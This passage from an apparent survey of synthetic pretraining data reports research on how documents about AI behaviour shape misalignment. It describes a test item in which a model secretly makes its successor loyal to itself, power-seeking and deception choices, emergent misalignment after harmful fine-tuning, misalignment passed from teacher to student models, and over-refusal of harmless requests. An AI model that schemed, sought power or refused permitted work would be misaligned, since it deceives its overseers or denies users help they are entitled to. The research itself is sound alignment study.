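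The kind of synthetic text mattered more than these changes in share. With s fixed at 0.5, twelve ways of rewriting the same source gave scores from 11.81 to 15.31, whereas lowering s from 1 to 0.5 never changed a score by more than 2 points. A larger generator did not help much. For mathematics problems, a generator with 27 billion parameters gave a score of 14.76, lower than the score from one with 1 billion.

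Training on text from SmolLM2 led to an average score of 16.55 across the four formats, compared with 14.49 for text from Qwen 3. The greater variety of SmolLM2's text seems to be part of the reason. When asked for mathematics problems, Qwen 3 always produced a problem and a solution, while SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68% of the time. But 115 of 1,000 Qwen 3 outputs began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

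Niklaus and colleagues report that training on synthetic text somewhat weakens everyday reasoning. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, their mixed models scored 7.4 to 7.7, compared with 9.3 for DCLM. Most of this gap seems to come from the choice of real text rather than the synthetic half, since FineWeb-HQ alone scored only 7.5, and mixing the tutorials with DCLM instead of FineWeb-HQ raised the score to 8.9. Models trained without any real text scored lower, from 6.1 to 7.0.

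### Documents about how AI systems behave

A developer can also add documents to influence how a model behaves. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on such text makes it more likely to act that way when told that it is an AI.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on this text unchanged. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the web text, and replaced them with repeats of the rest. They trained two more models on the full text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described AI systems facing the same temptations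 and behaving well. The documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and similar texts.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Of the 4,174 questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources about AI safety, and each of these had about 2,800 matching documents in each synthetic set. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

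The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. All the models had the same post-training, and the last two columns are results with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model, articles | Base model, textbooks | After post-training, articles | After post-training, textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Web text without AI | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
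| Web text and bad examples | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Web text and good examples | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Web text without AI, and good examples | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and most of the benefit remained after post-training. Doing both worked only slightly better than adding good examples alone.

The model trained on bad examples did worst on the article questions before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the model trained on web text alone. This did not happen when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only late in training. They suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of it.

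A model can also get a low score without training on the good examples. OLMo 2, a public model of similar size that did not train on these documents, chose the misaligned option in 7.7% of the article questions with the same prompt. It is also more capable and was trained on different data, so the comparison does not show which part of its training led to the low score.

### The same documents at different times

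In two other versions, Tice and colleagues added the documents only during midtraining or only in an extra stage of one billion tokens at the end. Each version used about 500 million synthetic tokens, which made up less than 0.1% of all the training text but half of the extra stage. The next table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions, without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless.

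| When the model saw the documents | s within that stage | Good examples, base model | Good examples, after post-training | Bad examples, base model | Bad examples, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 1% | 9.2 | 13.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Midtraining only | 1% | 6.0 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Final billion tokens only | 50% | 0.9 | 15.2 | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Without synthetic documents, the rates were 44.7% for the base model and 34.9% after post-training.

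In the base models, synthetic documents added late in training had a larger effect than eleven times as many tokens spread over the whole of training. The share of synthetic documents in all the training text is therefore a poor guide to their effect. Models given good examples only in the final stage did almost as well after post-training as models given them throughout. Developers can thus get most of the benefit by training a finished base model on these documents, which takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

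Moving the 500 million tokens from midtraining to the final stage brought them closer to the end of training and also raised their share of the stage's data from 1% to 50%, so the results do not show which change mattered. Separating the two effects would require a test with the same share in both stages, either 1% or 50%.

Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, because a full run took about 20,000 hours of GPU time. Their error bars show variation across question wordings but not across training runs. Some results are also hard to explain. For example, adding bad examples throughout pretraining and midtraining made the base model less misaligned than adding them in midtraining alone.

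### The cost to general ability

Tice and colleagues compared language models on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. After post-training, the average score was 49% with web text alone, 45% with good examples added throughout training, and 47% with good examples added only in midtraining or at the end.

Some individual scores fell much further. With good examples throughout, the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%, and the score on an easy science test fell from 85% to 74%. But PIQA also fell, to 54%, with bad examples throughout, so the good behaviour in the documents was probably not the cause. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples to the filtered web text, PIQA stayed at 66% and the science score at 84%, while a mathematics score fell from 35% to 24%. Because the losses appeared on different tests in different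 runs, they may be partly due to chance.

### When the documents resemble the test

Tice and colleagues wrote the test questions first and then generated thousands of documents about each situation in the article set. They acknowledge that the similarity between the questions and the documents may be the main reason the documents worked so well.

The textbook questions are a partial check against memorisation, since they had no matching documents and the improvement on them was about as large. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, and they share a format and many themes, such as deception and seeking power. The textbook results therefore show that the trained model did more than memorise answers to particular questions, but not that it would behave well in a long task with real tools.

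Two sets of stories about good AI systems left the model much more misaligned than the documents based on the test situations did. One set (881 million tokens, about 1.8% of midtraining) added friendly AI companions to classic fiction such as *Huckleberry Finn*. The other (346 million tokens) was about a virtuous character identified by a special symbol. The companion stories contained more tokens than the documents based on the test situations, so their small share of midtraining can't explain their weak effect.

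Tice and colleagues suggest that many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, and that a small model may not generalise from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions. However, when the prompt told the model to act as the special character, the model trained on the second set made fewer misaligned choices than one trained on ordinary web text.

Pretraining on good examples also failed to protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated requests. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixes made a model consistently more resistant. In one example, the model pretrained on good examples recommended "absolute censorship" after fine-tuning on risky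 financial advice.

### Compassion towards animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried to teach a language model concern for animals, a value that developers rarely train for. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to generate reports and policy papers in which helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally care about animals. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been post-trained, on either these documents or question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant gives compassionate answers.

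Their test, ANIMA, has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, research and urban planning. A language model grades each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether the answer suggests ways to reduce harm. The table gives percentage scores after different amounts of further fine-tuning on ordinary conversations unrelated to animals.

| Further fine-tuning examples | Documents | Question-and-answer pairs |
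|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The model trained on documents initially led by 36 points, but the lead disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The documents supplied 27 times as many tokens as the pairs, which may explain part of the lead. The grader was also a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model that wrote the documents, and might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing. The model trained on pairs gained 11 points from fine-tuning unrelated to animals, so the test probably measures general skill at answering questions as well as compassion.

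This result seems to conflict with that of Tice and colleagues, whose good examples still had a large effect after post-training on more than two million conversations. The effect also survived another 728 million tokens of fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and programming. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, since they added documents after post-training and Tice and colleagues added them before it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used much less text, about 5 million tokens of documents compared with at least 500 million. Neither study varied the order and the amount separately.

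The animal experiments also compared document sets of the same size but different content. With 5,400 documents in each set, those that linked compassion to AI systems made the model more compassionate than did those that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. In another comparison, documents about animals raised compassion towards people more than documents about urban density did, and this difference remained after further fine-tuning. The animal documents did not significantly change scores on HellaSwag or on tests for power-seeking.

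### Pretraining share and the spread of misalignment

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, directly tested whether the pretraining mix affects emergent misalignment. Testing this in natural language would require pretraining several large models, so they used an artificial language and GPT-2 small, a much smaller model.

Each input is a sequence of symbols representing steps, with a label for the task. Every task has two valid answers. In the easiest task, one answer is the last step and the other is the first. In the hardest, the steps belong to two hidden groups, and each answer is all the steps from one group. For each task, the researchers called one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is better.

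The experiment had four stages:

1. They pretrained four models in which misaligned answers made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples.
2. They fine-tuned each model to give the aligned answer in every task and domain (a domain is a set of steps and the order in which they tend to occur).
3. They fine-tuned it briefly on misaligned answers for one task in one domain.
4. They counted misaligned answers in the other 95 combinations of task and domain.

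When the brief fine-tuning used the hardest task, the rate of misaligned answers elsewhere rose from about 7% to 15% as their pretraining share went from 32.5% to 100%. With the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18% whatever the share.

A stronger effect on the task itself does not fully explain the increase for the hardest task. The rate of misaligned answers outside the fine-tuned combination rose from 20% to 37% of the rate within it. These figures imply that the rate within the combination rose only from about 35% to 41%.

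Askin and colleagues measured the rate of misaligned answers after the harmful fine-tuning, not the change it caused, so some of those answers may have been left over from pretraining. But the runs on the easiest task started from the same four models and showed no similar increase, so leftover answers are unlikely to explain the whole result. A more serious limitation is that raising the share of misaligned answers in the data used before fine-tuning also reduced the number of aligned ones, to zero at 100%.

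It is unclear whether the same would happen in natural language. The bad examples that Tice and colleagues added made up 1% of the text, far below the range tested here, and described bad behaviour instead of giving a misaligned answer to each prompt.

#### Harmless text from a misaligned model

Removing openly harmful text does not always make generated text safe to train on. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on narrow sets of harmful answers, then used the resulting models as teachers to answer ordinary prompts. Another model removed the answers that were harmful or incoherent. Students trained on the remaining answers still gave misaligned responses 29.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the teachers.

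The subject of the text mattered more than the amount. In a comparison using four of the teachers, students trained on answers to a broad range of prompts were misaligned 57.6% of the time, compared with 25.6% for students trained on the same teachers' answers to mathematics problems. The mathematics students saw more than six times as many examples per pass. The original model's rate was 6.7%. Students and teachers started from the same model, so text from an unrelated generator might be less risky.

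### Safety examples and over-refusal

Fine-tuning data often include harmful requests paired with safe replies. In the mixture used by Tice and colleagues, the listed safety sets supply about 110,000 of 2.15 million conversations, or 5% (the paper's main text gives 150,000, which would be 7%). These safety sets also supply about 10% of the answer pairs in the next stage.

Raising this share can lead to over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests that look like harmful ones. If every training request containing the word "kill" gets a refusal, the model may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Relying on the word is the same kind of shortcut as recognising a water bird by the water behind it. Giving the refusals more weight would strengthen the shortcut. Developers could weaken it by adding harmless requests that use the same words, paired with helpful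 replies.

A study of safety examples has to measure both harmful compliance and refusal of harmless requests. Suppose that a larger share of safety examples cuts a model's harmful replies from 10 to 5 per 100 harmful requests, but raises its refusals from 2 to 20 per 100 harmless ones. On a test with only harmful requests, the model would appear to have improved, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

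Tice and colleagues kept the share of safety examples fixed and did not report refusals of harmless requests. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found no significant change on StrongReject, which tests whether models resist attempts to get harmful answers but not whether they refuse harmless requests. Neither study can therefore show what share of safety examples would be best.

Tice and colleagues' results suggest that safety examples need to match the risk. Without a prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples made misaligned choices 9.2% of the time before post-training and 13.2% after. They attribute the increase to the subject of the safety examples, which mostly covered toxic language and dangerous requests from users, while the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.
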